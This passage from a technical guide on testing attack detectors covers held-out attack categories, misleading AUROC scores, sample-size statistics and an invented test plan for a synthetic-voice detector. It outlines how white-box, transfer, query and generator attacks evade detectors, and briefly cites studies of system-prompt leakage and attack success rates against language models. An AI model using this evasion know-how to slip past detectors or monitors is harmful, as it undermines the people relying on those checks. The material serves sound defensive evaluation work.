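Zaro then repeated most of the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. The lowest detection rates were 99.8% for both tree ensembles, 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and 93.2% for the FT-Transformer. The gaps between these rates and the held-out results changed by at most 3.5 percentage points. But satisfying the eight rules doesn't guarantee that a real series of packets could produce the altered features.

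#### Detectors designed for unknown attacks

An anomaly detector learns only from harmless signals and flags anything unusual, so every attack category is new to it. Zaro tested two at the same 1% false-positive rate, and both did worse on average than any of the four main detectors. An isolation forest caught 10.5% of the attacks and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. To raise an alarm, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of harmless traffic, which itself includes many odd connections.

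Zaro also tried a simple open-set detector, which can reject inputs that fit none of its known classes. It learned each known attack category as a separate class, and flagged a connection if it predicted an attack class or predicted "harmless" with low confidence. The random forest's average fell from 76.2% to 67.0%, while XGBoost's rose from 40.2% to 52.7%. The approach didn't close the gap for either model.

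Other studies are more favourable to anomaly detection. *A Hierarchical IDS for Zero-Day Attack Detection in Internet of Medical Things* (2025) reports good results from an anomaly detector on unknown attacks, and describes random forests as unable to detect them. The disagreement with Zaro may be partly because this paper compares models by accuracy, precision and recall, whereas Zaro held every detector to the same false-positive target.

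Low confidence isn't a dependable warning either. Across the ten training runs, ModernBERT rated between 37% and 60% of held-out path-traversal attacks as less than 5% likely to be attacks. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not send these.

#### A second data set and the study's limits

Zaro repeated the comparison on another collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three detectors and three seeds.

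| Detector | Known attacks, perturbed | Held-out categories, average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.1% | 71.0% | 28.1 |
| 1D-CNN | 96.3% | 28.5% | 67.9 |

The gap appeared again, but its size and the results for individual categories changed. XGBoost detected 4.2% of unseen password guessing in the first collection and all of it in the second. A result for a category in one data set may therefore be a poor predictor of the result for the same category in another.

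Zaro is the preprint's only author and used an AI assistant to help write the paper and to write and run the experiment code. Zaro reports having checked the code, data and analyses, and has published the code and the results for each seed. The neural networks were small and trained only briefly, and stronger ones might behave differently. There is also no proof that the attacks on them found the worst case, so the true gaps for these two detectors could be smaller. Zaro tested no defences, such as adversarial training.

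### Why threshold-free scores mislead

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a deployed detector uses only one. When port scans were left out of training, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on them but detected only about 10% at a 1% false-positive rate. On average, a scan scored higher than 94.9% of harmless connections, but it had to score higher than about 99% of them to raise an alarm.

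Suppose every scan outscores exactly 95% of harmless signals. The AUROC is 0.95, but the detector catches no scans at a 1% false-positive rate and all of them at 6%. In general, if the AUROC is A and the false-positive rate is f, with A no greater than 1 − f, the detection rate can lie anywhere between

0 and A / (1 − f).

Boughdiri and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.865, which is compatible with any detection rate from zero to 87% at a 1% false-positive rate.

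AUROC can also rank detectors wrongly for a particular use. Averaged over the held-out categories, XGBoost scored 0.966 and the random forest 0.963, but at the 1% operating point the random forest detected almost twice as much.

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Its detectors missed all 159 connections from two held-out categories, although one of them had an AUROC of 0.755. Weighted F1, a combined accuracy measure, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless.

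Some studies instead report a detector's false-positive rate at the threshold where it catches 95% of the attacks. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this measure alongside AUROC. It is useful for comparing models, but nobody could set that threshold in advance for a new attack category, because finding it requires scores from those attacks.

Testing at a single threshold can also hide a steep drop in detection at stricter thresholds. One trained copy of ModernBERT forwarded 81% of held-out path-traversal attacks when it was allowed to forward at most 5% of harmless requests, but only 6% when that limit was 0.1%. The tester should choose a few operating points before the test and report the detection rate at each, with AUROC as a supplement.

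### Other ways to hold out attacks

Researchers also hold out attacks by the program that made them, by date, or by the attacker's access to the model.

| Held out by | What it simulates | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The first encounter with a new kind of attack | New disguises for known attacks |
| Generator or tool | A new program for a known kind of attack | New mechanisms |
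| Date | Using a detector after its training data has aged | New mechanisms, unless some appear in the later data |
| Attack access | An attacker with different knowledge or feedback | New kinds of harmful signal |

A detector can perform much better on a held-out tool than on a held-out category. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. The study held out four attack methods in turn, and the detector caught at least 99.9% of the attempts from each with no false alarms. All four methods have the same goal, so the result doesn't conflict with Zaro's much lower rates for unseen categories. For a voice detector, the equivalent is to hold out one text-to-speech program while others remain in the training data.

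Zaro's split by date separated earlier from later examples of every category, so on its own it tested detection over time rather than detection of new categories. Combining the date split with a held-out category lowered average detection of unseen categories from 76.2% to 69.6% for the random forest, from 40.2% to 37.2% for XGBoost and from 25.8% to 18.2% for the 1D-CNN.

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) held out attacks according to the attacker's access to the model. They trained a detector of tampered images on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, then did the reverse. Accuracy was between 96.7% and 100%. Both groups of attacks make small changes to the same kind of image under the same limit, so this tests the detector on new perturbations of that kind. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of only about 30 attacked and 30 clean images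 per attack, which would be too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate. Ben Hmida and colleagues tried no adaptive attacks. They warn that another of their tests, in which they trained the detector on all six attacks, does not measure how well it detects unseen ones.

### Does a held-out category resemble a new attack?

A held-out category may be less familiar to the detector than most real zero-day attacks. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviewed 937 records of zero-day flaws and concluded that the flaw is new but the attack usually follows a familiar pattern. For example, Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, which they had long tried to do by other routes. Leaving out a whole category removes these familiar patterns as well as the new flaw, so a detector could do better on the next real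 attack than on the held-out category.

There is limited evidence that held-out categories can stand in for zero-day attacks. Jibunoh and colleagues based their analysis of novelty on 42 incidents, and the larger databases describe software flaws rather than the traffic an attack produces. The same researchers also argue that some zero-day attacks look statistically normal. A detector could miss those completely even if it did well on held-out categories.

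Log4Shell also allows a more realistic test, because detectors from before its discovery still exist. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran the attack against a public set of web-filtering rules from June 2021, six months before the flaw became public. The rules blocked every attack string placed in a request's parameters, because a rule written for another kind of attack happened to match. When the same strings were placed in the headers, which that rule doesn't check, the rules blocked only 2%. A tester who has kept old versions of a detector can test them the same way against any attack discovered since.

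In another respect, a held-out category may be easier to detect than a new one. The engineers who chose the sensor and features knew about port scans or replayed speech, and may have chosen measurements that reveal them. A new attack might leave no trace in those measurements. If a drone transmits in a band that the receiver doesn't record, no detector can find its signal in the recordings, and holding out each known category in turn won't reveal the problem.

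Known categories are also not a random sample of future attacks, and even if they were, results on six categories would only loosely bound the detection rate on a seventh. The tester should therefore report "detection of held-out known categories" instead of "zero-day detection rate", name each held-out category, and list the training categories most similar to it.

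## How many samples, repeats and categories are enough

The number of signals a test needs depends on the claim it has to support, so the tester should write down the claim first. The table gives the numbers for four common claims at 95% confidence, meaning that the method gives a correct answer in about 95% of repeated tests. It assumes that the signals are independent.

| Claim | Signals needed | Condition |
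|---|---|---|
| The detection rate is within 5 points of the measured value | 385 harmful | None; this is enough for any rate |
| The miss rate is below 1% | 299 harmful | The detector misses none of them |
| One detector catches more than another | About 430 harmful for each | True rates of 90% and 95%, and an 80% chance of noticing the difference |
| The false-positive rate is within 0.2 points of the measured value | About 9,500 harmless | A rate near 1% |

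### Estimating a rate

To estimate a rate p to within a margin E, the tester needs

n = z²p(1 − p) / E²

signals, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The product p(1 − p) is largest at a rate of 50%. For a margin of 5 points, that gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, so 385 signals are enough whatever the rate. If the tester is sure that the rate is near 90%, 139 will do. Halving the margin takes four times as many signals.

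For a false-positive rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the same formula gives a sample of 9,508 harmless test signals. At a site receiving 10,000 harmless signals a day, this margin means between 80 and 120 false alarms a day. With only 1,000 test signals, the range would be roughly 40 to 160.

The threshold also depends on a sample. If the tester sets it so that ten of 1,000 harmless signals raise alarms, the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The tester therefore needs to measure the rate again on fresh harmless signals.

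#### Wilson and exact intervals

The usual textbook interval around a measured rate p̂ is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The usual confidence interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), works badly near 0% and 100%, where safety results often lie. If a test records no misses, the interval shrinks to the single value zero, which *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) criticises as implying certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 100 items and found that these "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

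The Wilson interval includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. Its ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a classifier that finds 264 of 300 cases, or 88%. The textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7%, and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30 cases at the same rate, the two intervals differ more. The textbook interval is then 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

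The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. If a detector catches k signals, the lower end is the true rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching k or more. The upper end is the true rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching k or fewer.

An exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval for this reason, while Anglin considers both reasonable. For a pass-or-fail safety claim, the exact interval is the better choice because it errs on the side of caution.

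### When the detector misses nothing

If a detector misses none of n harmful signals, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector catches all 299 signals in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is just under 1%, because a detector that misses 1% of signals has a 4.95% chance of catching 299 in a row. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 signals with no misses. Dividing three by the number of signals gives nearly the same bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who wrote about medical studies with no recorded events.

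These bounds are one-sided, meaning the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate is higher than the bound. A two-sided 95% interval for the same 299 signals extends up to 1.2%, so the tester should state which kind was used.

A test that allows no misses is hard to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% requirement, but has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 signals. The tester can allow one miss by planning for 473 signals, but has to fix that number in advance. If the tester plans for 299 and extends the test to 473 after seeing one miss, a detector that misses 1% of signals has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

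### Comparing two detectors

To compare two detection rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of signals, the tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

signals for each detector. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it exists. For rates of 90% and 95%, n is about 430. Small miss rates take far more signals: to tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,670 per detector, the same number that Kaur reports.

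#### Using the same signals for both

Running both detectors on the same signals usually makes the comparison more precise, because a signal that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. In an invented example, detector A catches 180 of 200 signals and detector B catches 190.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 178 | 2 |
| A misses | 12 | 8 |

If the tester analysed the results as if each detector had been tested on different signals, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.1 to 10.1 points, so the detectors might be equally good. McNemar's test excludes the 186 signals on which the detectors agree. If the detectors were equally good, each of the other 14 signals would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then be 1.3%. This chance is called a p-value, and testers commonly treat a value below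 5% as evidence of a real difference.

Fewer disagreements also mean fewer signals. The number of shared signals needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of signals on which the detectors disagree) / (p₁ − p₂)².

With disagreement on 7% of signals and a difference of 5 points, about 220 shared signals are enough.

For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison that starts by treating all detection rates as equally likely. It gives the probability that B is better than A, which in this example is about 97%, even without using the pairing.

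#### Making many comparisons

A tester who makes many comparisons will probably find a difference that isn't real. With 20 independent comparisons of equally good detectors, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 p-values would have to be below 0.25%. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. The p-value of 1.3% in the example above would fail if it were the smallest of five, because its limit would be 1%.

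Whether results with no misses need a correction for testing many categories depends on the claim. Suppose a tester runs 299 signals from each of 20 attack categories and certifies every category that has no misses. If the true miss rate were 1% in all of them, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one would be about 64%. Using 597 signals per category reduces that chance to 5%. But 299 signals per category are enough if the tester makes a single claim, that all 20 miss rates are below 1%, and makes it only when no category has a miss. That claim is false only if at least one category has a miss rate of 1% or more, and such a category has at most a 5% chance of producing no misses.

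### Signals that come in groups

Clips from one speaker are not independent, because a detector that misses one of them is more likely to miss the others. The same is true of recordings from one device or one session. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of signals per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of signals by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten clips per speaker and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 400 clips from 40 speakers are worth only about 108 independent ones. The margin at a 50% detection rate grows from 4.9 to 9.4 points.

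More clips from the same speakers would barely help. At this correlation, 40 speakers are equivalent to at most 133 independent clips (40/0.3), however many clips each speaker records. A tester who needs the equivalent of 385 independent clips could use ten clips each from 143 speakers or one clip each from 385.

The correlation is the share of the total variation in the detector's errors that comes from differences between groups, not a measure of how similar the clips sound. An attack may work much better on some speakers than others, so the tester should estimate the correlation separately for attacked signals.

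Having few groups adds further uncertainty. Anglin corrects for this by multiplying the effective sample size by (z/t)², where z is 1.96 and t is the value that replaces it when there are few groups. For 40 speakers, the correction reduces the effective sample size from 108 to about 102. For ten speakers with ten clips each, it reduces it from 27 to about 20.

Anglin tested the correction on simulated data with a true rate of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true rate 93.0% of the time. Adding the correction raised this to 94.7%.

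Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and records how much the result varies. It needs to draw whole groups, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) did by resampling participants 10,000 times. In Anglin's simulation, drawing only people gave 91.7% coverage, while drawing people and then texts within each person gave 94.7%. The two-stage version was too cautious when there were about three texts per person.

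Bowyer and colleagues are more pessimistic about such corrections. They found that a different one, clustered standard errors, was unreliable with little data. Only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every sample size they tried. If a result depends on the choice of method, the tester probably has too few groups.

An effective sample size is also only a rough guide when the detector misses nothing. With ten clips per speaker and a correlation of 0.3, multiplying 299 by 3.7 gives an estimate of about 1,100 clips for a 1% bound. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own miss rate. Under that model, about 700 clips from 70 speakers are enough.

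### Signals, attack restarts and training seeds

Test results vary with the choice of test signals and with the random numbers used in the attack and in training. Adding test signals reduces only the variation that comes from the choice of signals.

Each signal counts as one sample, however many times the attack restarts on it. An attack with 20 restarts on 500 signals produces 10,000 scores but only 500 results, because the detector catches a signal only if it flags all 20 versions. To measure how much the attack varies, the tester should repeat the whole 20-restart attack with new random numbers. If the detection rate is 38% in one run and 31% in the next, the attack needs more restarts.

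Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. A second trial has to start again with a new operator or new random numbers, and carry nothing over from the first.

Kaur gives an example of why it matters whether a rate counts prompts or responses. Anthropic sampled five responses from its Claude 2 language model to each of 328 test prompts, and reported that four prompts produced a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Nobody can calculate the share of responses that are more harmful than a refusal, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 were. Confusing these two shares is like confusing, in a detector test, the share of signals that escape at least once with the share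 of transmissions that escape.

Training seeds matter when the claim is about a training method, as in a leave-one-category-out test. Suppose five copies of a detector, trained with different seeds, catch 92%, 90%, 85%, 94% and 79% of the same 1,000 signals. The average is 88%. Treating the 5,000 results as independent gives a margin of 0.9 points. The correct calculation for the seeds uses the five rates as five observations:

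margin = t × s/√5 = 2.78 × 6.0/√5 = 7.5 points,

where s is the standard deviation of the five rates. Even this margin covers only the variation between seeds on these 1,000 signals. Some detectors vary far more, as Zaro's intrusion-detector study found, so a tester may need 20 seeds or more.

If the claim is about one finished detector, the tester doesn't need to retrain it because its training seed is already fixed. The result then applies only to that trained copy.

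### Categories are a sample too

Running more signals from the same attack categories improves the estimate for those categories but provides little information about new ones. The sample size for a claim about new categories is the number of categories tested.

The tester first has to define when a category counts as detected, for example when the detector's true detection rate on it is at least 90%. Catching 29 independent signals out of 29 is enough to show this with 95% confidence. If the detector then detects all m held-out categories, and they are random draws from the categories it will face, the 95% lower bound on the share of new categories it detects is

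0.05^(1/m).

| Held-out categories, all detected | Lower bound on the share of new categories detected |
|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If the detector fails on one of the six categories, the lower bound falls from 61% to 42%. If it detects all six but two of them use the same mechanism, the tester should count those two as one, which gives a bound of 55%. Running 5,000 signals per category instead of 29 improves neither bound.

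Because known categories are not a random sample of future attacks, the true share could be lower than any of these bounds.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance p of escaping detection, the chance of at least one escape in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of evading the detector, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%. To keep that below 5%, the chance per attempt must be below 0.057%. To show this, the tester would need 5,257 harmful signals with no misses, instead of the 299 needed to show a chance below 1%.

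The formula works only if each attempt gives the attacker a fresh chance. Resubmitting the same file to a detector with no random steps produces the same answer every time, but a new recording, a changed radio channel or a newly generated voice might produce a different one.

The average success rate for one attempt is also not enough to predict the result of many attempts on the same signal. Suppose each of 100 signals has a 1% chance of escaping per attempt. After 90 attempts on each, about 60 will have escaped at least once. If instead one signal always escapes and the other 99 never do, the average for one attempt is still 1%, but after 90 attempts only that one will have escaped.

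In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested language models while making their responses more random. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. A tester who wants to know the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds therefore has to make many attempts on each signal.

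### When attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates may not measure the same thing. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing them is meaningful when the quantities behind the two rates are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. If either condition is not met, collecting more samples will not make the comparison meaningful.

In one published comparison, one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The researchers gave the first method 392 attempts at each goal and picked the most promising response, but gave the second only one attempt. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

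For a signal detector, a success rate could mean any of the following:

| What counts as a success | Which attacker the rate describes |
|---|---|
| One version of the signal, submitted once, escapes | An attacker with a single attempt |
| At least one of K versions escapes | An attacker who can try all K or knows which will work |
| A fixed perturbation, chosen earlier, hides a new signal | An attacker who reuses one perturbation |
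| The best of many fixed perturbations, chosen on the test signals, hides a signal | None; the rate is usually too high for new signals |

The last row overstates success because the tester picks the luckiest result. Suppose 50 perturbations each have a true success rate of 20%, and the tester tries each one on 100 signals. If the results are independent, the best-scoring perturbation will typically have a measured success rate of almost 30%. The tester should choose the best perturbation on one set of signals and measure its success on another.

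When a test compares categories of harmful signal, different success rates may reflect the choice of examples rather than how vulnerable the detector is to each category. For instance, the tester may have chosen loud examples of one category and faint examples of another.

#### Errors in judging success

A rate can also be wrong because the check for success makes mistakes. In a detector test, this is the check that an escaped signal could still do harm. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate is on average

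a × T + (1 − a) × F,

where T is the share of real successes that the check accepts and F is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The check is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured rates average 46% and 60%. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a comparison is fair, so the tester needs T and F for each detector and each attack.

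If the tester knows T and F, the true rate can be recovered:

a = (measured rate − F) / (T − F).

If T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 for the second system, the measured 60% corrects to (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. T and F are also estimates, so the corrected rate needs a wider margin of error than the measured one.

### What a clean result can prove

A clean result is one in which the detector misses nothing. Kaur asks how far such a result should change someone's belief. If the choice is between a high miss rate p₁ and a lower, acceptable one p₀, a clean result on n independent signals multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by

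Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

Suppose the rates are 1% and 0.5%. After 299 clean signals, Λ is 0.22, so odds of one to one become about one to 4.5. That many signals are enough to bound the miss rate at 1%, but they are only moderate evidence that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 clean signals, and a hundredfold takes 915. If both rates are ten times smaller, a hundredfold reduction takes 9,204.

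The target reduction in the odds that a system is unsafe depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur's rule is to approve a system only if those odds are below 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to delay a safe one needlessly. If L is 100 and the starting odds are one to one, the tester needs to reduce the odds a hundredfold.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and argues that skilled attack campaigns can provide evidence more efficiently than fixed tests. The company could benefit from that conclusion. The main formula and the sample sizes derived from it are still correct, but two statements about them are misleading.

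At a 1% rate with 520 trials, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed failure. Both results favour the safer rate, which Kaur acknowledges only later in the paper. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so even one failure favours the safer rate, with Λ about 0.15.

The other error is the claim in a table caption that two attack campaigns with the same success rate against unsafe systems differ a hundredfold in evidence. The table lists 3.17 bits for one and 2.92 for the other, where each bit halves the odds. The 2.92 bits are the total for five campaigns, so one campaign of the first kind provides about five times as much evidence as one of the second.

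The example behind that caption is still useful. If an attack campaign breaks a fraction q₁ of unsafe detectors and q₀ of acceptable ones, its failure to break a detector multiplies the odds that the detector is unsafe by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe detectors and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a detector, the odds that the detector is unsafe fall to a ninth of their earlier value. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable detectors, the odds fall only to two-thirds, because acceptable detectors rarely survive it either.

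The tester can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on detectors with known weaknesses, which Kaur calls a positive control. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires detectors that the tester already knows to be acceptable. If the tester can only say that q₀ is at most 30%, using 30% gives a cautious answer. With q₁ at 90%, a failed campaign then cuts the odds to a seventh of their previous value.

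## A complete test plan for a synthetic-voice detector

The company, figures and results in this plan are invented, except in the final comparison with existing standards. An electricity company worries that someone could clone an engineer's voice and phone its control room with a false instruction to switch off a power line. Its switchboard asks each caller for their name and reason for calling. A detector scores the recording, and the switchboard either connects the call or tells the caller that someone will ring back. For a callback, staff ring the number listed for the named person in the company's directory.

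The control room gets about 1,000 calls a day, so a 1% false-positive rate means about ten unnecessary return calls a day. The staff can manage that, so 1% becomes the operating point.

### The threat model

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Get one forged switching instruction, in a known engineer's voice, through to an operator |
| Point of action | The digital audio that the attacker's phone sends |
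| Permitted change | Added sound at least 20 dB weaker than the speech; the words must stay clear and the voice recognisable |
| Voice material | Up to two minutes of the engineer's speech |
| Knowledge | Type of model and its public pretrained network known; parameters, threshold and training data unknown |
| Responses | Whether the switchboard connects the call, a few seconds after the recording |
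| Cost of failure | The switchboard blocks a phone number after five flagged calls |
| Resources | 40 phone numbers, ten calls a day from each, for 30 days |

All four attack families apply to this detector. The company's contract gives the tester the detector's parameters, so the tester can measure the worst case with a white-box attack. An outsider can download the pretrained network and public collections of fake speech, which is enough to train surrogates for a transfer attack. A query attack is possible because callers learn the decision within seconds and can hang up before an operator answers. The generator family applies because public voice-cloning models need only a short recording of the victim.

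### Setting the numbers

| Item | Number | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine calls to set the threshold | 9,500 | A true false-positive rate within about 0.2 points of 1% |
| Genuine calls to check it | Another 9,500 | A measured rate with the same margin |
| Attacked clips per family | 400, two from each of 200 speakers | A margin of at most 5.6 points |
| Flagged calls per attacker | 200 | 40 numbers × 5 flags |
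| Total calls per attacker | 12,000 | 40 numbers × 10 calls × 30 days |
| Synthesis methods | 12 | Nine for training and rotation, three sealed |

The genuine calls should cover a whole year, including storms, when callers shout over wind from mobile phones. The margin of 0.2 points assumes that the calls are independent. If 1,900 callers make five calls each and the correlation within a caller is 0.1, the 9,500 calls are equivalent to about 6,800 independent ones, and the margin grows to 0.24 points.

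With a correlation of 0.3 between clips from the same speaker, the 400 attacked clips give about as much information as 308 independent clips. Recording five clips per speaker instead of two would add 600 clips but reduce the margin of error only from 5.6 to 4.6 points.

The attacker needs only one call to get through, so they can use a whole month's calls on a single clip. The tester therefore allows the query attack up to 200 flagged and 11,800 unflagged calls for each of the 400 clips. The test could require 4.8 million submissions, which take less than three days in the laboratory at 20 per second. The limit of 12,000 calls is generous to the attacker, because 400 extra calls a day would raise the control room's traffic by 40% and somebody would probably notice.

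The twelve synthesis methods have to differ in mechanism, not just in the program used.

### The running order

1. The tester, the developers and the control-room manager sign the threat model, the numbers and the pass rule.
2. The developers freeze the detector. They set the threshold with the first 9,500 genuine calls and record a checksum of the code, parameters and threshold.
3. Someone outside the development team seals the test data. This person has held the three sealed methods since the project began, and now also locks away the 200 speakers' recordings and the second set of genuine calls.
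4. The tester runs the controls.
5. The tester runs all four attack families on the same 400 tasks.
6. Listeners check every clip that escaped.
7. The tester combines the results task by task.
8. The tester opens the sealed methods and runs them once.

The developers run the rotation before they freeze the detector because its results can guide development. They leave out each of the nine methods in turn and retrain with five random seeds each time, which takes 45 training runs. They then train the final detector on all nine methods.

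#### Controls

The controls show whether the test itself works. In this case, they give the following results:

| Control | Flagged | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of 9,500 genuine calls | 105 (1.1%) | The threshold doesn't suit new calls |
| 400 genuine recordings by the 200 test speakers | 6 (1.5%) | The detector recognises the recording session, not the cloning |
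| 400 cloned clips, unaltered | 392 (98%) | The detector fails without any attack |
| The same cloned clips with random noise, 20 dB weaker | 388 (97%) | Noise alone explains some of the later misses |
| White-box attack with no perturbation limit | 0 | The attack has a bug |

If the detector had flagged 200 of the test speakers' genuine recordings, its 98% on cloned clips would mean little.

#### The four families

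The tester has to give every attack family the same tasks, or the results can't be combined. A perturbation attack starts from an existing clip, but a generator doesn't need one. The plan therefore defines a task as one speaker saying one sentence, such as an instruction to open a particular circuit breaker. The first three families start from a cloned clip of that sentence, made with one of the nine known methods. The generator makes its own clip of the same voice saying the same words.

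| Family | How the tester runs it | Calls to the target per task |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Gradient attack on the whole detector and a simulated phone line, 1,000 steps, five restarts | Not limited |
| Transfer | Joint attack on three surrogates, tuned on a fourth | 1 |
| Query | Decision-based search designed to raise few alarms | Up to 200 flagged and 11,800 unflagged |
| Generator | Public cloning model tuned on surrogates; the best of 20 candidates, chosen on a surrogate | 1 |

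Each finished clip passes once through a simulated phone line whose settings the attacks never used. All four versions of a task get the same settings, so a noisy line can't make one family look stronger than another. The tester also plays 50 of the clips over real phone lines to check the simulation.

Listeners then judge whether the words are clear and the voice is recognisable. If a perturbed clip escapes the detector but fails this check, the attack has failed on that task. Listeners also check the generated clips before submission, and the tester replaces any that fail, so all 400 are valid.

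### Combining the attacks task by task

The combined result counts a task as detected only if the detector flags the version from every family. Five tasks are enough to show the effect:

| Task | White-box | Transfer | Query | Generator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 2 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Flagged | Missed |
| 3 | Missed | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |
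| 4 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| 5 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The combined rate is lower than any single rate because the generator succeeds on task 4, where the white-box attack fails. It can never be higher than the lowest single rate, and would equal it if every other attack succeeded only where the strongest one did.

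These are the results of the full test:

| Attack | Tasks detected, of 400 | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 392 | 98% | 96% to 99% |
| White-box | 244 | 61% | 56% to 66% |
| Transfer | 336 | 84% | 80% to 88% |
| Query | 316 | 79% | 74% to 84% |
| Generator | 288 | 72% | 67% to 77% |
| Any of the three outsider attacks | 260 | 65% | 60% to 70% |
| Any of the four | 220 | 55% | 49% to 61% |

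The intervals treat the 400 tasks as 308 independent ones. The first row uses the Wilson interval.

The tester can't work out the combined 55% from the four separate rates. Multiplying them gives 29%, which would be right only if the attacks succeeded independently. The combined figure could be anywhere from 0% to 61%, and 55% is close to the upper end because the attacks mostly succeed on the same clips. The white-box attack succeeds on 156 tasks, and the other three families together succeed on only 24 tasks where it fails.

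Of those 24 tasks, 21 are ones where only the generator succeeds. The query attack succeeds on the other three, which reveals a small fault in the test. The white-box attack should have found these escapes too, because it has the same perturbation limit as the query attack. Counting them lowers the white-box rate to 60% and leaves the combined rate unchanged. If there were 30 such tasks, the tester would have to repair the white-box attack before reporting any results.

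### What the results mean for the control room

The combined detection rate of 55% applies to an attacker who has the detector's parameters and either can try every method or knows which one will work. The rate is 65% against the attacker in the threat model, who doesn't have the parameters. A leak of the parameters would therefore lower the detection rate by ten percentage points.

The attack fails on 316 tasks. In 290 of them it reaches its limit on flagged calls first, and in the other 26 it reaches its limit on total calls. Blocking a number after three flags would therefore probably help more than lowering the daily call limit.

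The detector catches the generator attack 72% of the time, but the attack is still a practical threat because it needs only one call per task and no search. An attacker who doesn't mind which engineer they imitate can try five voices from a single phone number. If the results were independent, at least one of the five would get through 81% of the time.

None of these figures covers an unfamiliar synthesis method. On the three sealed methods, the detector catches 40% of the clips, with no perturbation at all:

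| Sealed method | Clips detected, of 400 |
|---|---|
| A | 328 (82%) |
| B | 124 (31%) |
| C | 28 (7%) |
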